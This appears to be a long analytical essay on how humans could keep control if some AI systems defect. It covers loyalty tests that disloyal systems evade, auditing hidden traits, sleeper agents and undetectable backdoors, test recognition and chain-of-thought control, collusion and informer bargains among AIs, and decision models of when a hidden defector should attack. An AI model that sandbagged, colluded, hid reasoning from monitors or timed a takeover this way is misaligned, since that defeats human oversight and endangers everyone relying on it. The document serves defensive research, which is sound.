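A second developer, even one some way behind, might therefore help defenders more than another million copies of the leader's model. Tom Davidson took roughly this position in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. He thought that being six months behind could be tolerable, because an AI takeover that depends on factories and other physical equipment would take years to prepare. He wrote that Buterin's argument should make people happier about a world in which only one company solves alignment, and that it was a reason not to merge the companies into a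 single project. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too long, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. A defender using a different base model might catch what copies of the leader's model would miss, but only if the defender's model is capable enough to detect it.

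## Knowing which systems are still loyal

A defending system that shares nothing with the attacker may still be disloyal for reasons of its own. Once people suspect that one system has defected, they have to decide quickly which of the others to keep using, and they can err by leaving a disloyal system running or by switching off a loyal one. In the 100-unit example, operators shut down 20 units that nobody could vouch for. This stopped any disloyal units among the 20, but it may also have switched off loyal ones.

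### What a loyalty test leaves behind

In this invented example, people rely on 100 systems, 90 loyal and 10 disloyal, and switch off every system that their test flags. The test wrongly flags 10% of loyal systems and catches 95% of disloyal ones, but it might catch only 20% of the disloyal ones if they recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The table gives the average result in each case.

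| | Test catches 95% | Test catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal systems still running | 81 | 81 |
| Disloyal systems still running | 0.5 | 8 |
| Disloyal share of those still running | 0.6% | 9% |
| Loyal systems switched off | 9 | 9 |
| Disloyal systems switched off | 9.5 | 2 |

The good test achieves most of what the defenders want, although nearly half of the systems they switch off are loyal. When the disloyal systems recognise the test, 9% of the systems still running are disloyal, only slightly below the 10% the defenders started with, and the defenders have lost nine loyal systems.

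Defenders might not notice that the test had weakened. The weakened test flags 11 systems and leaves eight disloyal ones running. Defenders who still believed it caught 95% of disloyal systems would infer from the 11 flags that there had been only about one, and that it was probably already off.

Whether to keep the systems that pass depends on what they do. Among the systems that pass the good test, there are 162 loyal ones for every disloyal one, so keeping them makes sense unless one disloyal system does more than 162 times as much harm as one loyal system does good. With the weakened test, the limit is about 10 times. A system that answers customers' emails would probably stay below either limit, but one that commands drones could exceed both.

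Copies of one model tend to fail together, so if all ten disloyal systems are copies of one model, a single verdict covers them all. The good test then has a 95% chance of removing all ten and a 5% chance of leaving all ten, in which case about 11% of the systems still running are disloyal. If the 90 loyal systems are three models with 30 copies each, there is also a 27% chance that the test wrongly flags at least one model, which would remove at least 30 loyal systems. But the defenders only have to judge four models instead of 100 systems, so they can spend 25 times as long on each.

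### What auditors have managed to find

Researchers can measure how well such tests work by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and then to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three could study its weights and training data, while the fourth could only question it from outside, as most customers of a commercial model must.

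Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They made 56 versions of open-weight models, based mainly on Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden traits that it was trained not to admit to. The traits ranged from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses at its trait, which counted as a success if any of them was right.

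The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% using the best tool, which made the model continue many pieces of raw text and so sometimes reveal what it had learned in training. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. One tool, which adjusted the model's internal workings to make it more honest, hindered the investigator because the models often confessed to faults they did not have and the investigator followed the false leads.

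The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But all 56 models had a problem to find, so the experiment measured how often the investigator missed problems, not how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models for a second team to audit. Two of the models sandbagged, underperforming on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

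The testers then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still judged only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging every model. Taylor and colleagues caution that only one team took part and that it tested a handful of models others had built to fool it, so the scores don't show how well auditors would usually do. The testers had done better in a practice round with simpler models.

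Testers did remove the sandbagging by training a model on a single correct answer to the task in question, which restored its full ability. Training on other tasks did not work. The technique is useful when defenders know which task a system might be failing on purpose and what a good answer looks like. It is less useful against a system that would defect only in some future crisis, because nobody knows which situation to train it on.

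### Planted behaviour that is hard to remove or detect

Even when people know about a bad behaviour, they may not be able to train it away. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until a trigger appeared. The trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). The planted behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke the behaviour sometimes made the problem worse by teaching them to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

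Detection has improved since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The largest model the scanner examined had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model has. The paper also cites probes that read a model's internal activity and, in sleeper agents, distinguished imminent defection from normal behaviour almost perfectly. Another method it cites is a specialised kind of training that made planted behaviour easier to remove.

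A scanner can also raise suspicion without confirming it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The paper's method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" near the top, but none of these phrases triggered the behaviour. An operator with that result would have good reason to worry but could not demonstrate the behaviour to anyone else.

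In theory, an attacker can evade any scanner. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. The program approves any application that has been changed slightly to carry the signature. However many applications the bank tests, it would have to forge a signature to trigger the check, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

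Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from someone who has the complete program and its training data. The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers used to start training. The researchers proved this for two fairly simple kinds of model and left open whether it extends to other popular training methods. The proofs therefore don't show that somebody could do the same to a large language model, but they do show that even a thorough inspection can miss a backdoor.

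Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on this threat when the attacker plants a backdoor by slipping poisoned examples into the training data, as many would. If those examples are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise the triggers too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a trigger rule that is too difficult for the defender to learn this way. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fitted this pattern. The result doesn't cover Goldwasser's methods, which plant backdoors in other ways.

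It also assumes that defenders already have examples of the trigger at work. They might collect some after a first attack, so the result is more useful for finding other infected systems than for preventing the first defection.

Someone has to plant these backdoors, so a model that acquired bad goals by accident during ordinary training would not have a cryptographic lock on its behaviour. But a misaligned model that helped train its successor could plant one. In AI 2027, Agent-4 does something similar when it designs Agent-5 to serve it.

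### Recognising the test and controlling the reasoning

The test caught 95% or 20% of disloyal systems, depending on whether they could recognise it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of AI at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

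Newer models raise the possibility of a test unprompted. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure rose to 50.6% when Astra could reason for longest. In one test, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the testing period was short and Astra often showed awareness of tests, Apollo did not regard such low rates as substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned.

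OpenAI has some evidence that Astra doesn't behave well only because it thinks it is being tested. When the company replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, even on tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. But a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

Defenders can learn a lot from the reasoning that models write down, known as their chain of thought. One expert told Fortune (2026) that reading it was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the July attack on Hugging Face. Astra's chain of thought is less useful because it tends to be shorter and often leaves out the evidence a monitor would need.

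Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave its models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Once, when told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

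OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave in its tests and found no sign that the model could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, a sensitive monitor that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. Astra was better at hiding deliberate underperformance, even from monitors designed to spot it. If a defending AI withheld its best work, a monitor would have no destructive action to detect. OpenAI concluded in its *Safety overview* (2026) that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

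AI itself might develop such techniques. Eli Lifland, who worked on AI 2027, commented on Kokotajlo's post that whether people could evaluate alignment in 2028 seemed more important than whether they could build aligned human-level AI. Misaligned systems that had learned to read other models' goals would then have to keep the method secret, perhaps for a long time.

### Checking the work instead of the worker

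Defenders don't need to know whether a system is loyal if they can check everything it produces. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding by hand that 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes a while, but anyone can quickly confirm it by multiplying, whoever supplied the answer.

A machine-checked proof extends this to much harder questions. Somebody writes down a claim, for example that no input can make a certain program read past the end of a list. The author of the proof then writes out every step in a strict formal language, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. Finding the proof may take an enormous search, but the checker only has to read it through. The check fails if any step breaks a rule, so a disloyal author can withhold a proof but can't pass off a false one unless the checker has a flaw.

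Proofs of this kind are most naturally used on software, and one could have ruled out the mistake behind the CrowdStrike crashes. The method has been too expensive for most programs. The proof that an Australian team completed in 2009 for seL4, the core of a small operating system, was more than 20 times as long as the program. AI that can write long proofs cheaply would remove much of that cost, and defenders could use the AI even if they didn't trust it.

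Some engineering problems also qualify. A proof can show that a chip's circuits multiply correctly, or that a bridge stays within its limits under certain loads. The bridge's proof depends on equations for how steel behaves, which engineers have to test in the ordinary way.

Proof is little help with strategy, intelligence or command. Nobody can prove from agreed rules that a blockade will work. An AI that reports an enemy's preparations can attach photographs for people to check, but it could have left out others that suggested otherwise. A commander with seconds to act on an AI's advice has no precise definition of good advice to check it against, and people often can't tell whether an order was good even years later.

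Checking would still help the defenders in the 100-unit example if units that nobody could vouch for took over work whose results people can check. Suppose 10 of the 20 units that operators switched off came back to write proven software for payments and hospital supplies. The 10 trusted units that had been doing the replacement work could then return to the defence, giving it 25 units instead of 15 against the attacker's 30. The defenders would still need trustworthy systems for the fighting.

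People might also try to verify how a model was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways a trainer could prove that it ran an agreed procedure correctly, though producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof would also have to show that the trainer chose its random numbers honestly. It could rule out tampering, but it couldn't show that the agreed procedure produces a loyal model.

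### Competing advisers and the wrong proof

Eric Drexler thinks people could safely use untrusted AI even for questions whose answers can't be proved. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) proposes dividing large tasks among many systems, as human organisations do. Some AI models would compete to propose plans and criticise one another's. People would choose a plan with advice from other competing systems, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and separate systems would monitor the results and report to people. If one adviser gave a misleading answer, a rival would have a reason to expose it.

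Drexler therefore considers it unnecessary to guarantee that a superintelligent AI will behave well. He also considers such a guarantee insufficient, because somebody else could still build a dangerous AI. He does want better alignment, partly because it makes AI more useful.

His proposal depends on the critics not colluding, and on people being able to tell which critic is right. Taylor's testers had contradictory evidence about the five models throughout, but still condemned the harmless ones. The proposal also suits decisions that can wait for a person, such as choosing between rival plans for a new power grid over several months, but OpenAI's agents needed only hours to get deep into Hugging Face's systems.

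With a proof, people don't have to choose between persuasive critics, but they still have to decide what to ask for. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, doubted that humanity could ever bind a superintelligence to a deal, even if the superintelligence supplied mathematically verifiable tools for enforcing it. He thought it would design the tools to exploit bugs in the proof checker or to mislead people about what the tools did.

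The first danger seems more manageable. A proof checker can be small enough for experts to examine line by line, and defenders can run several written by different people, although Knight and Leveson's students showed that separate authors can make the same mistake. Also, Ruthenis was thinking of a superintelligence, and a weaker system might not find a flaw that experts had missed.

Misunderstanding is harder to prevent, because a proof checker can't check whether a claim is the one people needed. A bank might prove that its software never loses a payment, but overlook that the software could still send the payment to the wrong person. If the bank asks an AI to write the claim as well as the proof, it has to trust that AI again. But claims are usually much shorter than the programs they describe, so more people can read them, and Drexler's competing critics could look for gaps.

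Even a proof of a well-chosen claim may not cover what matters most. Engineers could prove that a drone never fires without an order from an authorised commander. But if a disloyal system is advising the commander, the drone could fire at the wrong target on a valid order without contradicting the proof.

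## Whether defenders' AI would side with the attacker

A defending system whose weights and goals both differ from the attacker's can still change sides if the attacker offers it more than people do. No defending unit changed sides in the 100-unit example. If five of the defenders' last 15 units had, the attacker would have finished with 35 units and the defenders with 10.

### A bargain that leaves people out

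Eliezer Yudkowsky expects offers of this kind to succeed. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, he imagines a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that all want different things. He thinks the natural result is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". They could do this without liking one another, as long as each does better from a deal than from a fight.

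Human conspirators often fail because they can't trust each other. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could solve this by reasoning about one another's code. Suppose two programs must decide at the same moment whether to help or cheat each other, and each can read the other's code first. If each has a rule to help if the other's code shows that it will help in return, and otherwise to cheat, both help. Neither would gain from a rule that cheats, because the other would read it and cheat too. Yudkowsky thinks people can't join such a deal because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

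Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that designs tiny machines and a second AI that checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. Even without knowing the checker's goal, the designer can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its design through, and a checker able to verify the commitment would approve the design. Yudkowsky also suggests a cruder method, in which the designer hides a new superintelligence inside the design. The designer builds it so that the checker can see that this superintelligence will divide the universe between the two AIs.

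One objection is that AIs with unlimited ambitions would each want control of the universe, so any alliance between them would be temporary. But two such AIs would still rather defeat humanity and toss a coin for the universe than let people switch them both off, since half a chance is better than none. This reply works if being switched off is the only alternative, but it is weaker if one of the AIs could do well by siding with people.

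It is harder to believe that AIs could read each other's code. Nobody can yet tell from a model's weights whether it will keep a promise. An AI would also need a copy of its rival's weights, which companies guard closely, and some assurance that the rival was running on them. Superintelligences might manage all of this. But they would also have to keep the method from people, so the bargain is safe for them only if it includes every system that can read the others.

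### Making collusion hard by design

Eric Drexler thinks that whether AI systems collude depends on conditions that developers can choose. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints his lists of those conditions, which come to six pairs:

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few systems have to agree | Many have to agree |
| Refusals | The plan survives a few refusals | One refusal ruins the plan |
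| Similarity | The systems share histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Messages pass through a few limited channels |
| Repetition | They deal with each other often and see the results | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| Knowledge | All of them know that these conditions hold | They don't know their situation |

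Developers often have ordinary reasons to choose the options in the right-hand column. A company that uses Drexler's competing advisers, for instance, also gets more reliable answers. If it uses a fixed model with no memory of earlier problems, the model can't reward another system for past cooperation. Drexler also suggested denying systems a shared clock, so that they can't time a joint move, and rerunning them from a saved state to see whether they ever act differently.

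Adding critics helps less when the same thing would keep them all silent, just as it helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten critics review a plan for a power grid, and each has a 30% chance of reporting a trap that the planner has hidden in it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is about 3%. If the same bribe would sway either all of them or none, the chance is 70%, the same as with one critic.

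When Drexler posted his argument for discussion in 2022, Yudkowsky replied that it took "a certain hubris" to expect 20 much smarter entities to betray one another when they would all do better by cooperating, since they might think of a strategy that people had missed. Drexler rejected this as an argument and said that dismissing promising approaches called for "something like a theorem". Yudkowsky answered that there would be no formal proof, and that he could believe relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate. He asked how people would use those weak systems to protect themselves from stronger ones six months later. Drexler replied that the weak systems could design defences, which people would build before the stronger systems arrived. By this point they were arguing mostly about timing, as Carlsmith does with his sweet spot.

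Drexler was writing about systems that answer questions, but an AI that runs a freight network needs a memory and exchanges messages with the same partners every day. Integration therefore tends to move systems into the left-hand column. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart in July, but they found a message board. Drexler claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so defenders would have to spend resources keeping part of their AI in those arrangements.

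### Whether people could offer a better deal

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post in 2025, Lukas Finnveden wrote that the American government might well buy military AI from several companies. But he thought that even systems with entirely different development histories might all be misaligned, and might then overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson asked why they would collude with each other and not with some group of humans, since one misaligned faction that teamed up with people could inform on all the rest.

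Finnveden favoured offering AIs deals, but didn't think this would reliably prevent a takeover if they were far smarter than people, widely deployed and strongly motivated to acquire resources. He expected them to find some way to communicate with each other. Davidson agreed, but pointed out that they could communicate with people at least as easily. A conspiring AI that wanted to talk to people could therefore do so, but AIs with a secret channel could still plan without anyone listening.

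They disagreed more about promises. Finnveden doubted that humans would credibly offer AIs a large percentage of all future resources, and added that giving so much away would itself be a significant loss. Davidson thought people had the advantage because they are committed to upholding their legal institutions, whereas a misaligned AI would be breaking the law and lying to seize power, which would make its promises to other AIs less believable. He compared this to revolutions, after which the winners often turn on one another. Finnveden replied that the AIs wouldn't have to rely on promises, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, for example (to invent a case) by each controlling a different part of the power supply.

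Davidson thought people could try to arrange the same thing, and that a few people could make an offer without all of humanity agreeing to it. Finnveden doubted that a few people could offer enough without a government. They would struggle to give an AI legal rights that others were unlikely to revoke, or weapons it could later use to punish a broken promise. An AI that wanted little might be content with a large bitcoin wallet.

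An informer also has to be believed. Finnveden expected that once AIs reached some level of ability, people would probably be unable to judge which faction was misaligned. He thought debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides and a person decides, would stop working. His main reason was that AIs may know things people cannot check, but he also noted that an AI can make an argument so tangled that nobody can show where it goes wrong. Davidson could still imagine plain evidence, such as records of an AI trying to copy its own weights out of the company. He accepted that a careful conspirator might choose only plans too complicated for an informer to explain, but this would at least limit its options.

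Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, whereas humans might not be. Finnveden put the chance that people would make the necessary offer at less than half, even if it would work. Davidson argued that people could make a good offer, but that doesn't resolve Finnveden's doubt about whether they would act sensibly.

### The price of an informer

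A hypothetical example shows how large such an offer would have to be. Three AIs plan a takeover that they think has a 90% chance of success, and they will split the spoils equally. Each expects 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.3 of the total. If failure leaves an AI with nothing, and it values every extra share equally, it should inform on the others in exchange for any certain reward worth more than 0.3 of the total.

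That is an enormous price if the spoils are most of the world's future wealth. People could pay only the first plotter to come forward, much as competition authorities often spare the first cartel member to confess. A bigger plot is also cheaper to break because each member expects a smaller share, only 4.5% of the spoils with 20 equal partners.

A much smaller reward would win the AI over only if it gains very little from extra resources. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, so that four times as much is only twice as good, the smallest reward that would win it over only drops from 30% to 27% of the spoils. The table compares this AI with one that has no use for more than 1% of the spoils. It shows the smallest reward that would win each over, as a share of the spoils, depending on how likely the AI thinks people are to give the reward.

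| | Certain to pay | 95% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that values every extra share equally | 30% | 32% | 60% |
| AI with no use for more than 1% | 0.9% | 0.95% | No reward is enough |

The second AI has modest wants, and the takeover already gives it a 90% chance of satisfying them all, so it won't inform unless it is more than 90% sure that people will give it what they promise. The first AI needs to be only a little over 30% sure, if people offer it everything. Davidson is right that people needn't offer much to an AI with modest wants, but such an AI has to trust them more before it will inform.

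The AI may doubt more than people's honesty. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that people will believe it, an 80% chance that they will then act in time, and an 80% chance that they will then reward it, its chance of a reward is about 51%. Doubt about its partners makes it easier to win over. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will share as agreed, the smallest reward that would win over the first AI falls to 15%, and the second AI has to be only 45% sure that people will reward it. Davidson's courts and Finnveden's bargaining power both matter because they change one side of this comparison.

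Each AI also has to guess what the others will do, like soldiers deciding whether to join a coup. If it thinks each of its two partners has a 20% chance of informing first, the plot's chance of success falls from 90% to about 58% and its expected share to 19%. That makes it more likely to inform, which should worry its partners in turn. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes using this fear by planting agents whose reward comes from detecting and reporting collusion, or by paying ordinary agents from a "bounty pool" when they flag suspicious behaviour. Even imperfect reports could deter a plot. But bounties also reward false accusations, and a disloyal AI might accuse a loyal one first.

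In the 100-unit example, if eight of the attacker's 30 units had switched sides, the defenders would have led by 23 to 22. An informer that warned the defenders before the attack could be worth much more to them than the single unit it adds.

### What experiments on collusion have found

Most experiments on collusion between language models concern prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 sell competing products over many rounds without seeing the formula for demand. When two agents were both patient, meaning they were instructed to maximise long-run profit, their prices settled about 22% above the competitive level. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one reduced this markup to 10%, and giving one agent less information about its rival's past prices reduced it to 7%. With three patient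 sellers the markup was 36%, but with five it was 3%. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one made almost no difference (21%), because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

This mostly fits Drexler's list, since larger numbers, differing aims and poor information all made collusion harder. But those sellers were all versions of one model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested models from four companies in four-seller markets where the agents couldn't message each other. It covered every mixture of one, two or four models and ran each 20 times for 200 rounds. Lee scored profits on a scale where 0 is ordinary competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. Markets with only Claude agents averaged 0.79, Gemini 0.72 and DeepSeek 0.24. GPT agents scored −0.15 because their prices drifted so high that customers left.

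Mixing models did not reliably help. Two Gemini agents and two Claude agents scored 0.92, higher than either model alone. The market with one agent from each company scored only 0.02, but the drop was not statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures. That market also included GPT, and markets with GPT seldom settled on stable prices. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting, so stronger models might behave differently.

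Lee's markets also contain a rough equivalent of the informer's choice. If three sellers hold the cartel price, a fourth that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents cut their own prices only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut them. A seller could probably have gained by undercutting the cartel, yet 17 of the 20 all-Claude markets ended with near-monopoly profits. But the agents didn't know how large the gain would be, and they may have held their prices more from habit than from loyalty to the cartel.

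Enforcement seems to reduce collusion better than instructions do. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, but telling agents not to collude did not. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as matching pairs. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that oversight could curb collusion in auctions with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that urgency could sustain it even under scrutiny. Sellers that colluded more often earned less overall.

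These pricing agents were making money for their owners, as instructed, at their customers' expense. The experiments are therefore evidence that models can coordinate without exchanging messages, but much weaker evidence that they would betray the people they work for.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) comes closer to testing disloyalty. It examines whether GPT-6-Luna agents that had begun approving each other's summaries went on to other misconduct. Colluding agents accepted work they had been told might be wrong in 2 of 27 episodes, compared with 0 of 29 for agents saved before they began colluding and 0 of 27 for agents whose memory had been wiped. If the two acceptances were distributed at random across all 83 episodes, both would fall among the colluders about one time in ten. The colluders did not lie to protect their partners. That is mildly reassuring, but it comes from ten saved histories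 of one model, and those agents had far less to gain by lying than an AI offered a share of the world would have by siding with an attacker.

A willingness to report wrongdoing can also cause trouble for defenders. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes WhistleBench, a set of tests for how readily a model reports misconduct without permission. An attempt counts if the model messages an official, a journalist or an authority inside the organisation without the user's approval, or saves incriminating correspondence somewhere it shouldn't. A model that exposed a conspiracy this way would be acting against its instructions, and it might be mistaken. Defenders could avoid some of this conflict by giving every system an approved way to report the others.

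## Choosing the moment to defect

An attacker that chooses when to fight can outnumber defenders whose total forces equal its own. Suppose the two sides each have 50 units of AI. Some of the defenders' units will always be offline for updates or busy with other work, so perhaps 40 can respond on an ordinary day and only 25 on a bad one. The attacker can get all 50 of its units ready and wait for a bad day, when it will outnumber the defenders two to one. The defenders' lowest readiness therefore matters much more than their average. Strategists use the term "initiative" for the advantage of choosing when, where and how a conflict begins.

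### The treacherous turn

The best-known version of this danger is the treacherous turn, a term from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and attacks once it is strong enough to win. As it becomes more capable, it may behave even better because it better understands what people want to see.

Bostrom imagined a scenario in which people find for years that smarter systems cause fewer accidents. They test each new system in a confined setting, see that the smartest ones behave best, and are most confident just before the attack.

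The argument shows only that a good record under supervision is weak evidence against such a turn, not that any particular AI is planning one. It also depends on the AI having long-term goals and enough self-control to pass up smaller gains. OpenAI's agents showed little self-control in July, when they wrote out their plans in records the company could read.

Bostrom's account does not specify how strong an AI would need to be before defecting. An AI that waited until it was certain of success might wait so long that people detected or replaced it. Governments face a similar choice about when to use their spies and the codes they have broken.

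### Saving a surprise until it is worth most

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asked when a government should risk a means of surprise and when to save it for something more important. Britain, for instance, ran captured German spies as double agents during the Second World War. Their reports had to be mostly accurate for Germany to go on believing them, and Britain later used the agents to mislead Hitler about where the D-Day landings would come. If Britain had used them for a major deception in 1942, Germany might no longer have believed them in 1944.

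Axelrod, a political scientist, illustrated the choice with dice. His figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player collects $3 for every spot showing when they stop. Stopping at the first roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better makes $8.25, the highest average possible. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the rolls cost more than the six pays.

Two of his conclusions are uncomfortable for defenders. He thought leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes get large, which makes sense if the opponent has been honest in small matters so that it can deceive them in a big one. He also thought better means of observation might increase the potential for surprise. One reason could be that people who trust their instruments are easier to fool through them.

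Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned the idea into a model of hacking. The attacker has a "resource", meaning a way to exploit a weakness in somebody's computers. Its *stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. Its *persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker leaves it alone. The stakes vary from year to year, and the attacker knows today's stakes but only the likelihood of future ones. Its best policy is to use the resource whenever the stakes reach some threshold. If q is the chance that they do so in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w the worth today of a dollar next year, the value of the resource is

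V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first part covers the years when the attacker uses the resource, gains G and may be able to use it again. The second covers the years when it waits. Solving for V gives

V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S))

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year at 1 to 6, w is 0.9, P is 0.8 and S is 0.4. Using the resource every year is worth 5.47, using it only when the stakes are three or more is worth 5.77, and saving it for a six is worth 2.94. Higher persistence raises the best threshold because waiting is safer, while higher stealth lowers it because the resource is more likely to survive being used.

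A takeover attempt has almost no stealth, since an AI that tries and fails is unlikely to get a second chance. With stealth at zero and persistence at 0.9, Axelrod and Iliev's formula gives a best threshold of four when the roll of a die sets each year's stakes, so the attacker acts in half of years. If the six faces are instead worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold is 16 and the attacker acts in a third of years. Axelrod and Iliev think international affairs are more like the second case, because the most important events matter far more than typical ones. They conclude that people shouldn't judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, since an attacker may be saving its capability for when the stakes are higher.

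Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is China's withdrawal of rare earth exports in 2010. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China, which supplied 97% of the world's rare earth exports, abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan, which imported half of that supply and needed it to make electronics and cars, released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China so that nobody could cut them off again. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China used up a weapon on a fairly small dispute when it could have lasted for years.

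An AI system that many firms depend on is in a similar position. If it withdrew its services early over something minor, it would show people how much they relied on it, and they could start reducing that reliance. A defector that relies on withdrawal therefore has more reason to wait than one with a hacking tool that a patch could soon make useless.

### How long a hidden defector would wait

Unlike Axelrod's governments, an AI planning a takeover may become steadily more likely to succeed as people give it more to run. If so, it should wait as long as its chance of success next month, multiplied by its chance of lasting until then, exceeds its chance of success today.

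Suppose the AI faces a 10% risk each month that people will discover or retire it. If its chance of a successful attack would rise from 40% to 50% over the month, waiting gives it a 0.9 × 50%, or 45%, chance overall, so it waits. If its chance would rise only from 80% to 84%, waiting gives it 75.6%, so it attacks now. With a 10% monthly risk, its chance of success has to grow by about a ninth of its current value each month to justify waiting, so an AI whose chance is already above 90% should never wait.

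The next table applies the rule to an AI whose odds are 40% today, rise to 50%, 59%, 67%, 74%, 80%, 84%, 87%, 89% and 90% over the following nine months, and then stop improving. All the numbers are invented.

| Monthly risk of discovery or retirement | When it attacks | Odds on that day | Chance of lasting until then | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | After 8 months | 89% | 85% | 76% |
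| 10% | After 3 months | 67% | 73% | 49% |
| 30% | At once | 40% | 100% | 40% |

Closer inspection helps the defenders by catching some defectors and pushing the rest to attack sooner, while they are weaker. In the last row, the AI always attacks before inspectors catch it, but its chance of winning is about half that in the first row. Axelrod and Iliev make the same point about software flaws. When more people search for flaws, each one is likely to stay usable for less time, so its owner uses it sooner. Defenders should therefore prepare to fight before they tighten inspections.

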